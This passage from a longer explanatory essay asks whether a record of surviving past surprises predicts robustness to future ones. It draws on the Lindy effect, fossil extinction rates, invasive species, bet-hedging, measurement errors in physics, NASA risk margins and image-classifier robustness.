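Lehman and colleagues contrast two strategies for coping with a changing world. In "anticipate-and-train", which they say much of machine learning follows, people collect a wide range of problems, add the variations they can foresee, train one policy on all of them and release it. In "diversify-and-filter", many different policies face the world's problems in the order in which they arise, and new variants of the survivors replace the policies that fail. Lehman and colleagues think evolution, market competition and science largely work this way.

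They credit evolution's robustness to four features:

- Lineages have to persist, and the test never ends. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted predators, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.
- Life keeps diversifying, so at any time there are many different bets on what the future will be like.
- Each organism is part of the environment of others, so one species' adaptation is another's surprise.
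- Evolution can revise any part of an organism, including how it learns.

Reinforcement learning usually lacks the first feature. Most programs multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a catastrophe 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as one now, so it has almost no effect on the program's choices.

Filtering is useful only if policies that have survived so far are more likely than untested ones to survive what comes next. Lehman and colleagues say the strategy implicitly relies on this tendency, known as the Lindy effect, and suggest that it might be formalised.

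### The Lindy effect

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect in 1982 after a story about comedians' careers, and that Taleb later extended it to books and technologies. In Taleb's version, a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40.

This pattern follows if lifetimes obey a Pareto law, under which something that has reached age *t* has a chance of (*t*/*u*)ᵃ of reaching a later age *u*. Adding up these chances over all later ages gives the expected remaining life:

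∫ (*t*/*u*)ᵃ d*u* = *t*/(*a* − 1), with *u* running from *t* to infinity and *a* above 1

If *a* is 2, the expected remaining life equals the current age. Suppose foragers have followed one habit for 200 years and another for 10. With *a* = 2, the older habit has about a 1% chance of failing in the next year and the newer one about 17%.

A few very long lives raise the average, so it can mislead. With *a* = 2, 40-year-old books stay in print for another 40 years on average, but half go out of print within 17. Ord notes that the median remaining life equals the present age only if *a* is 1, and the average remaining life is then infinite. The claim that things last as long again as they have lasted so far can therefore be true of the average or the median, but not both.

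Taleb connects the effect with things that grow stronger under stress, but Ord shows that it can also appear when nothing grows stronger. Suppose half of all flood plans have a 10% chance of failing each year, the other half have a 1% chance, and no plan ever changes. In the first year, 5.5% fail. After 50 years, only about 1.1% of the remaining plans fail each year, because nearly all the fragile ones have gone.

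A town choosing between an old plan and a new one doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since both favour the old plan. But if the cause is winnowing, keeping a fragile plan in use for longer won't make it stronger. The advantage of age is also limited. In this example the failure rate can't fall below 1%, so a plan that has lasted 500 years is hardly more likely to keep working than one that has lasted 100. Ord shows that the effect continues indefinitely only if some items in the mixture can have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero. The effect can appear even when every item is becoming *more* likely to fail, provided the risk doesn't rise too fast.

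Winnowing also works only if some policies are more likely to survive than others. If a million lineages each have a one-half chance of surviving each upheaval, about one will survive 20 upheavals. Its chance of surviving the next one is still one half, despite its long record.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast a lifetime from age alone. If we come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. Ord reports that Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. But the range is so wide that a 39-year-old flood plan would be forecast to last between 1 and 1,521 more years. Ord adds that such forecasts can be too high exactly as often as they are too low and still be very inaccurate.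 One example is the prediction that each person will live as long again as they already have, which gives a 90-year-old another 90 years.

### What extinction rates show

Fossils allow a direct test of whether long survival predicts further survival. In the 1970s the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species' chance of dying out doesn't depend on how long it has existed. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, tested this on fossil mammal genera (groups of closely related species). She plotted the share of genera still alive at each age on three kinds of graph. A straight line would mean that extinction risk rises with age if both scales are ordinary, stays constant if only the share is on a logarithmic scale, and falls with age (the Lindy effect) if both scales are logarithmic.

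An extinction risk that stays constant with age fitted best for the even-toed ungulates (antelopes, pigs, hippos and their relatives) and for most other mammal orders. These comparisons of fit don't rule out a weak effect of age, but they count against a strong one. If the genera in an order had differed greatly in lasting robustness, the less robust ones would have tended to die out early, and the older survivors would have been noticeably safer.

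Van Valen's explanation was that a species never wins permanently, because new adversaries replace the ones it has beaten. This fits Lehman and colleagues' third feature but creates a problem for their argument, because a lineage can keep improving without becoming any safer if species keep creating new threats for one another. A long record of survival may still help to distinguish between large groups with different extinction rates, but it seems to be little help in predicting which genus within an order will last.

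### Counting the failed invaders

Lehman and colleagues support their case with invasive species. In the late 1980s, ships carried zebra mussels from Europe to the Great Lakes in their ballast tanks. The mussels spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes, although their ancestors had never lived there. But people notice the zebra mussel because it succeeded. To judge how robust species generally are, one also has to count those that arrived somewhere new and died out.

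Ecologists have long used a "tens rule", by which about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) reports that the evidence for it was mixed from the beginning and that a growing number of studies question it. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that both mammals and birds succeed much more often than the rule predicts. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) examined records in which 56% of amphibian introductions (206 of 371) and 47% of reptile introductions (560 of about 1,200) succeeded.

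These figures seem to support Lehman and colleagues, but failures often leave no record. *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) shows that missing failures inflate the recorded success rate. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 introductions succeed, and observers record 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. The records will then contain 90 successes and 180 failures, so a true success rate of 10% will look like 33%.

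Success also depends on how many individuals arrive, not only on the species. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a review of many studies, found that larger groups are more likely to establish themselves, and that the number of arrivals matters most between 10 and 100. Insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds establish themselves in 61% of cases, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, partly because people release so many of them.

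The best evidence here for using a track record comes from *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, which covers 95 species brought to Taiwan. Of the species that had already invaded at least two other countries, 59.0% established themselves, compared with 23.2% of the rest. Past success elsewhere therefore predicted success in Taiwan. Trade may explain some of the difference, since people may release popular cage birds in large numbers wherever they sell them. Settling in two countries also shows only that a species can cope with new places, not that it can cope with a new disease.

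### Bet-hedging

Biologists can also explain exactly why the policy that does best on average may not survive. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A specialist plant multiplies its numbers by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, while a generalist multiplies by 1.2 every year. The specialist's average is higher, at 1.6. But a good year and a bad year multiply its numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so its long-run growth factor is √0.6, or about 0.77 a year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 specialists have shrunk to about six, while 1,000 generalists have grown to about 38,000.

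*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* credits Lewontin and Cohen with showing that the geometric mean of a population's growth factors determines its long-term success when conditions fluctuate. Bet-hedging means accepting lower average growth in return for steadier growth. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* distinguishes a conservative form, in which every individual avoids risk, from a diversified form, in which individuals differ. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that germinate at different times.

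A lineage can grow faster by diversifying than by playing safe. If 27% of its offspring each year are specialists and the rest are generalists, it multiplies by about 1.69 in good years and 0.93 in bad ones. Its long-run growth factor is about 1.25 a year, which is higher than either type achieves alone, even though specialists alone would die out.

*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that the geometric mean is not a probability of survival. The geometric mean describes growth over a very long run, and a small population may not last that long. For example, a bad year that multiplies the population by 0.2 reduces five plants to one.

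The calculation also assumes that the same kinds of year keep coming back, which is a more serious limit for unknown unknowns. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* explains that recurring extremes allow bet-hedging to spread. If a new disease kills every generalist, a lineage of generalists ends, however well it has done in ordinary good and bad years. The mixed lineage survives if its specialists happen to resist the disease, but nobody could have chosen the 27% with that disease in mind.

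### Is the lineage robust, or the individual?

The mixed lineage does well although many of its members die. A village that includes both the forager and her neighbour is in the same position. Each woman still has to decide which surprise is more likely, but the village doesn't, because one woman would survive the deadly new variety and the other would survive the blight.

The two kinds of robustness can conflict. Suppose ten towns each have a different flood plan, and each plan has an independent 30% chance of failing in an unforeseen flood. The chance that all ten fail is about six in a million. If every town instead adopts the best available plan, which has a 10% chance of failing everywhere at once, the chance of losing all ten rises to 10%, but the average number of flooded towns falls from three to one. Sharing a plan therefore makes each town safer but makes it more likely that all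 ten flood together. Lehman and colleagues raise a similar worry about hundreds of self-driving cars that run the same policy, since one rare weather condition could make them all fail on the same day.

Much of the robustness they describe belongs to lineages, which can persist by changing; they do not claim that every organism is robust. For instance, a human mutation can produce a working sixth finger because the body's existing program for development can make another finger. A lineage that can vary in useful ways may outlast one that is better adapted to present conditions.

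This makes a record of survival harder to use as a measure of any particular policy. If a lineage survives by replacing its way of life every time conditions change, none of those ways of life has survived for long. A town that has rewritten its flood plan after every disaster for 300 years has evidence that it is good at rewriting plans, but its current plan may have been through only one flood.

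### Training models in order of date

Waiting centuries for a record of survival is rarely practical, but a program can replay history quickly. Lehman and colleagues suggest training competing language models on text in the order in which people wrote it, so that the models diversify and changes in the world weed some of them out. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports the general idea. It argues on theoretical grounds, without testing the claim, that an open-ended search for novelty has to run alongside ordinary optimisation.

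Other researchers have trained models on text in date order, but for different purposes. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that start with text up to December 1999 and continue year by year, with a saved version for each year to 2024. The aim is to keep information about later events out of each version, which also makes the models suitable for date-split tests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked this by asking for the winners of US presidential elections. The 1999 version correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and, as intended, got all five later elections wrong.

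Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, come closer to measuring whether training in date order helps models cope with change. They invented yearly records for 25,000 people, including where each person worked, and trained some models on the records in date order and others on the same records shuffled. The date-ordered models knew the latest period best and forgot earlier ones, while the shuffled models did reasonably well on every period. But the date-ordered models needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. The smallest date-ordered model took 51 steps to correct a fact, compared with 88 for the smallest shuffled model.

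The forgetting is a serious problem if an old danger returns. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes earlier work by Santosh and colleagues that found a similar bias towards recent material. The best method in that work kept the date order but mixed in older examples.

Faster learning is also different from robustness to a surprise. In Zhao and Zhu's experiment, someone supplies the new fact, and a new employer is only a new value of a variable the model already has. None of these projects keeps a population of rival models and discards the ones that fail, so they don't test the filter.

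## Whether past surprises and past robustness are a guide to future ones

Nobody can test a policy against a surprise that hasn't happened yet, so people have to rely on the past in one of two ways. Some set aside a share of probability for surprises, which assumes that surprises will keep arriving at roughly their old rate and size. If they don't, the critics of formalisation are right to distrust such numbers, and planners do better to limit their possible losses. Others rank policies by a hidden test or by how long they have survived, which assumes that robustness to one kind of surprise carries over to another. If it doesn't, a village is safer with many different policies than with the one that scored best.

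### How often physicists have been surprised

Measurements of physical constants provide an unusually clear record of surprises, because physicists measure the same quantity repeatedly, estimate their error each time, and later obtain a much better value. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

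A new value counted as a surprise if it differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation, the usual measure of uncertainty. If physicists had judged their uncertainties correctly, and errors followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, this would happen about 2% of the time. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties were surprises. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Most of these results are better than those of psychological experiments, in which people asked for ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value typically miss it 20–45% of the time.

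Some errors of this kind come from unknown unknowns. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives the example of LEP, a particle collider near Geneva. For its first five years, nobody thought that local trains might affect measurements of the Z boson's mass. Better monitoring then showed unexplained changes in the collider's magnetic field, which physicists eventually traced to current that leaked from the railway and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe. An error like this can make a later value disagree with an earlier one, so people can count such disagreements without having anticipated the cause.

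Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used records of past errors to correct new estimates. He analysed repeated physical measurements, national population projections and projections for the US energy sector, and found that experts had underestimated their uncertainty. He therefore replaced the far ends of the normal curve with an exponential curve, whose slope he took from the past errors.

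Shlyakhter proposed that risk analysts use the statistics of past errors to hedge against errors that nobody suspects. In the simplest exponential curve, the chance of an error larger than *z* standard deviations is e^−*z*. The chance of an error above three standard deviations is then 5%, compared with 0.27% under the normal curve. The chance of one above five is 0.7%, compared with about 6 in 10 million.

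### How large the surprises are

Bailey's much larger study suggests that even an exponential curve is too optimistic. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For two results *x*₁ and *x*₂ with stated uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, he calculated

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

For example, if one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so *z* is 4. The table shows how often *z* exceeded three levels.

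| Measurements | *z* above 2 | *z* above 3 | *z* above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Expected from a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

The chance of a large disagreement falls roughly as *z* to the power −ν, where ν is between about 1.6 and 3.3 for these groups. If ν is 2, a disagreement twice as large is about a quarter as likely. Bailey notes that the earlier studies that found exponential curves, including Shlyakhter's, all left out some measurements. The largest of these studies rejected the most discordant 20% of its data.

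The pattern also seems to last. When Bailey kept only measurements made since 2000, ν hardly changed for most groups, going from 2.0 to 2.1 in nuclear physics, from 2.75 to 2.6 in particle physics and from 3.3 to 3.2 in medicine. This is what one would expect if past surprises were a guide to later ones, though it isn't a forecast, because the full record includes the newer measurements. Stable particles, which are often easier to study than others, were an exception, and their newer measurements agreed much better. Bailey couldn't tell whether physicists had become better at judging their uncertainties or the newer experiments were more alike.

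He offers an explanation for why large errors remain so common. Researchers check a result by repeating it under different conditions, and these checks are more likely to reveal a large error than a small one. Under his model, ν is roughly *N* − 1 + α, where *N* is the number of independent checks and α measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, before any checks are made. If α is 1, ν is 2 after two independent checks and 10 after ten. But checks usually share people, equipment or theory, so a laboratory that makes ten checks may have made only two independent ones.

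These records favour the view that unforeseen errors can have useful probabilities, but only for a special kind of surprise. A constant has one true value, so every mistake in measuring it appears as a wrong number on the same scale. The surprises that can hit a town, such as a flood, a power cut and poisoned wells, have no common scale of this kind.

### NASA's margin for unlisted risks

Engineers face a messier version of the problem when they estimate the chance of a disaster by listing the ways it could happen and adding up their probabilities. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the real risk of a new rocket and crew capsule might be much higher than the calculated risk, and called for a "healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the acceptable limit. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated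 Risks*, tried to estimate from experience how large that margin should be.

For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and his co-authors used a risk model that NASA had built using what it learned from both fatal accidents. Other analysts had applied this model to the Shuttle as it was before each flight, and found that the chance of losing the crew on the first flight had been about 1 in 12. A 1982 estimate had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and his co-authors removed what the accidents had revealed and recalculated the risk. The ratio between the risks calculated with and without that knowledge shows how much a careful analysis at the time would have missed. They made rougher comparisons for other systems.

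| System | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, before the 25th flight | Risk as later understood, against what a detailed analysis would then have found | About 5 |
| Shuttle, before the 87th flight | The same | About 3 |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | Estimated early failure rate from all causes, against known causes only | About 10 |
| Atlas rocket | The same | About 3 |
| Delta rocket | The same | About 1 |
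| Nuclear reactors | Core-melt accidents worldwide, against the rate predicted by an early US study | 4 to 10 |

The Soviet Union developed the Soyuz family under extreme time pressure, whereas Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues therefore expect the ratio to be higher for new or complex technology, for organisations that don't put safety first, and for projects short of time or money.

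The ratios are less precise than they look. The figure of 4 for reactors comes from three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, compared with a predicted rate of 1 in 20,000. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.8 to 12. The prediction was also for American reactors, but two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

Another difficulty with the Shuttle ratios is that, according to Benjamin and colleagues, both accidents came from underappreciated risks, not unknown ones. Engineers knew that the rubber seals that failed on Challenger could fail in the cold, and that foam like the piece that fatally damaged Columbia could harm the orbiter, but they underestimated these risks. The reactor record includes something closer to an unknown unknown, because existing risk analyses did not cover the operators' errors at Chernobyl.

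### Widening an estimate

The airline example shows how such a factor affects a decision. As before, the airline should load $500 of spare fuel if the chance of a $5 million shortage is above 1 in 10,000. Suppose its analysts add up the chances of a shortage from every cause of delay they know of and get 1 in 30,000. The expected loss from flying without the spare fuel is then about $167, which is less than $500, so the airline doesn't load it.

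If the analysts multiply their estimate by 3 to allow for causes they have missed, the expected loss is $500 and the two choices are equally good. If they multiply by 5, the expected loss is $833 and they should load the fuel. With Delta's ratio of 1 they should leave it behind, and with the Soyuz family's ratio of 10 they should load it.

Using any of these factors assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones, much as the Good–Turing estimate assumes exchangeability. The airline also has to judge which past cases are similar enough to its own to use. Airliners are a mature technology, which suggests a low factor, but a new route or a new type of engine would suggest a higher one.

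Multiplication also assumes that the unlisted risk is proportional to the listed one. Suppose the airline buys better weather forecasts, which halve the listed risk from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 60,000. With a factor of 5, the total is now 1 in 12,000, so the analysts would leave the fuel behind. But the forecasts may not have reduced the risk from causes missing from the list. If that risk was four times the original listed risk and has not changed, the total is 1 in 6,667, and the airline should still load the fuel.

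Ord and colleagues could hardly estimate the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and even a rough factor helps with that estimate. Where many similar systems have failed, analysts can estimate from experience how much the whole calculation tends to underestimate the risk of failure, but they have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### When independent methods agree

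Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, argues that, as well as using the record of past errors, scientists can put a limit on how large unsuspected errors are likely to be by measuring the same thing in several independent ways. A large unsuspected error is less likely if the methods agree, and any disagreement probably means there is something nobody has understood.

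A simplified calculation shows how strongly agreement between two methods can support their answer. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of being completely wrong, and a wrong method has a 5% chance of matching any given answer by luck.

1. Both methods are right, and therefore agree, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
2. One is wrong but matches the right answer by luck with probability 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009.
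3. Both are wrong but match each other by luck with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.
4. The methods therefore agree with probability 0.8195, and their shared answer is wrong in 0.0005 of that, or about 1 case in 1,600.

A 1% chance of a hidden fault that gives both methods the same wrong answer would raise the chance that an agreed answer is wrong to about 1.3%, some 20 times as high as before. This fault would account for nearly all the risk, and the methods' agreement would provide no evidence against it.

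Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Bailey found that physics measurements published at about the same time are more likely to agree, which suggests that physicists share methods or are influenced by each other's results. He concludes that past agreement can set only a lower limit on how common large errors are, because the measurements may all share the same error.

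Hatfield compares two ways of allowing for unsuspected errors in a calculation. William Press (1996) treats each measurement method as either right or completely wrong. José Luis Bernal and John Peacock (2018) assume that every method may be somewhat off and that its uncertainty may be misjudged. In one test with simulated data, Hatfield replaced one of four measurements with a false one. Ordinary Bayesian calculation found the right answer in 40% of trials, Bernal and Peacock's approach in 41% and Press's in 90%. The simulation suited Press's approach because it produced exactly the kind of error he had assumed.

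The results were worse in a real case. Hatfield asked how much energy a laser pulse would need to trigger fusion that released more energy than the pulse contained. He started from an illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1, and allowed answers between 2 and 100. The ordinary calculation gave a 90% range of 9 to 12 megajoules. Press's method widened it to 7 to 33, and Bernal and Peacock's to 4 to 73. In December 2022 the US National Ignition Facility succeeded with a laser pulse of about 2 megajoules, below all three ranges.

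The example used an invented estimate, so it isn't a fair test of either method. But Hatfield had noted that earlier surprises in this field usually made fusion harder than expected, and adjusting the estimate to match that history would have moved it further from the truth.

Hatfield also tried the methods on an emergency as it unfolded. On 10 November 2020 he combined four forecasts of daily UK deaths from COVID-19 at the winter peak, which ranged from about 1,700 to 4,100. Both methods allowed for much higher numbers. A more infectious variant that the models had not included then appeared. Deaths peaked at about 1,400 a day, but only after the government had imposed further restrictions, so nobody can say which forecast was right. Warnings about surprises are often hard to check because people act on them.

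To settle whether past surprises predict later ones, researchers would have to fix their corrections in advance and test them on later results in many unrelated fields. Hatfield suggests blind predictions of this kind. If events that the corrected estimates put at 1% happened about 1% of the time, there would be a strong case for giving unforeseen events a probability. Present evidence comes close to this standard for repeated scientific measurements. For new machines, it supports a correction factor between 1 and 10, and for a policy that a government will try only once, it supports very little.

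### Whether robustness carries over in image classifiers

Whether robustness carries over is easier to test in computer programs than in towns, because researchers can expose hundreds of programs to the same surprises. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or deliberate attacks, and others were natural, such as new photographs from a different source or video frames.

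A classifier that is better in general will usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues measured what they called effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy on the new photographs) − (accuracy expected from the score on the old ones)

A classifier's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy expected from the trend among ordinary classifiers. If ordinary classifiers that score 76% on the old photographs typically score 64% on the new ones, a classifier that scores 76% and 67% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

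Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Most techniques for making classifiers robust had no effect on robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of photographs, which helped in several cases but didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy. The ImageNet-UA results also suggest that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to others, since training harder against one attack lowered scores on others.

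More encouragingly, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues, found that accuracy under familiar conditions closely predicted accuracy under changed ones. This held across many classifiers and several tasks, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, but the link was weaker for some artificial changes and for images of human tissue from different hospitals. The two results are compatible because general skill carried over to many new conditions, while special protection against one kind of change usually didn't protect against another.

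*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) questions how far even the encouraging result extends. It argues that many standard tests leave out the changes that would break the pattern, those in which a previously helpful clue becomes misleading. The deadly new mushroom is such a change. In the old wood, the forager who trusts wide, thick caps most firmly gathers the most food, but once the new variety arrives, she is the most likely to die. A tester who tried foragers only in woods where wide, thick caps were safe would wrongly conclude that skill in one wood predicts survival in the next.

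If robustness to one surprise usually carried over to others, hidden tests would be a good way to choose a policy, even with a modest number of surprises. The evidence from classifiers supports choosing the classifier that performs better in general when the changes are mild. It gives much less reason to trust a defence because it passed a test against one particular threat, or to trust general skill when the change may make a familiar clue indicate the opposite of what it did before.

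### Organisations that survived an earlier surprise

Bailey looked at six leading national laboratories, including those of the United States, Germany and Japan. When they compared standards of mass, length, electricity and similar quantities, their results agreed unusually well. He estimates that at this level of consistency only about 0.1% of results would be more than five standard deviations out. When the same laboratories measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon, ν fell from about 10 to about 2, and his fitted curve implies that more than 6% of pairs would disagree by more than five standard deviations.

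The laboratories had the same reputation and resources in both cases, yet nobody could have predicted their errors in analysing the salmon from their reliable record with kilograms. Chemical analysis may be harder, so this doesn't show that a good laboratory has no advantage over a poor one.

NASA's history is similar. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after the Challenger accident reduced the total risk of losing a crew by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. After that change, more foam struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. The great deal NASA had learned about seals did not protect it from a change to the foam. Investigators of both the Challenger and Columbia accidents also blamed pressure to keep to schedules and budgets, which the repairs after Challenger had not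 removed.

Experience carried over from Thor to Delta because the two rockets shared much of their design and engineers could replace the parts that had failed. It also carries over within a programme. For the four launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined, total risk halved about every 40 flights while engineers were still finding and removing hidden faults. A town that rebuilds its pumps after each flood may become safer in the same way, but mainly from floods that test the pumps.

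Bailey mentions a theory that would explain this pattern, called "highly optimized tolerance". It says that designers with limited resources use them to protect against the disturbances they expect, which makes the system very robust to those disturbances and extremely sensitive to others. If the theory applies to a flood plan, success against familiar floods could even be a warning sign, because the town may have achieved it by neglecting something else.

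The UK's pandemic planning shows that preparations based on one surprise can transfer poorly to the next. The government wrote its 2011 pandemic strategy after the relatively mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, and planned for influenza. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The strategy focused on coping with the effects of a disease that would spread widely, and too little on stopping the spread. The government had foreseen a pandemic, but its assumptions about influenza served the country badly when a coronavirus arrived.

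A few cases like this can't show how often robustness carries over, partly because inquiries follow failures more often than successes. To settle the question, researchers would need to rank many governments or organisations by how well they handled one kind of emergency and see whether the same ones did better in an unrelated emergency. They would have to allow for wealth, general competence and how hard each emergency struck, and choose the pairs of emergencies before looking at the results. Otherwise they could easily decide that two crises were similar because the same organisations coped with both.
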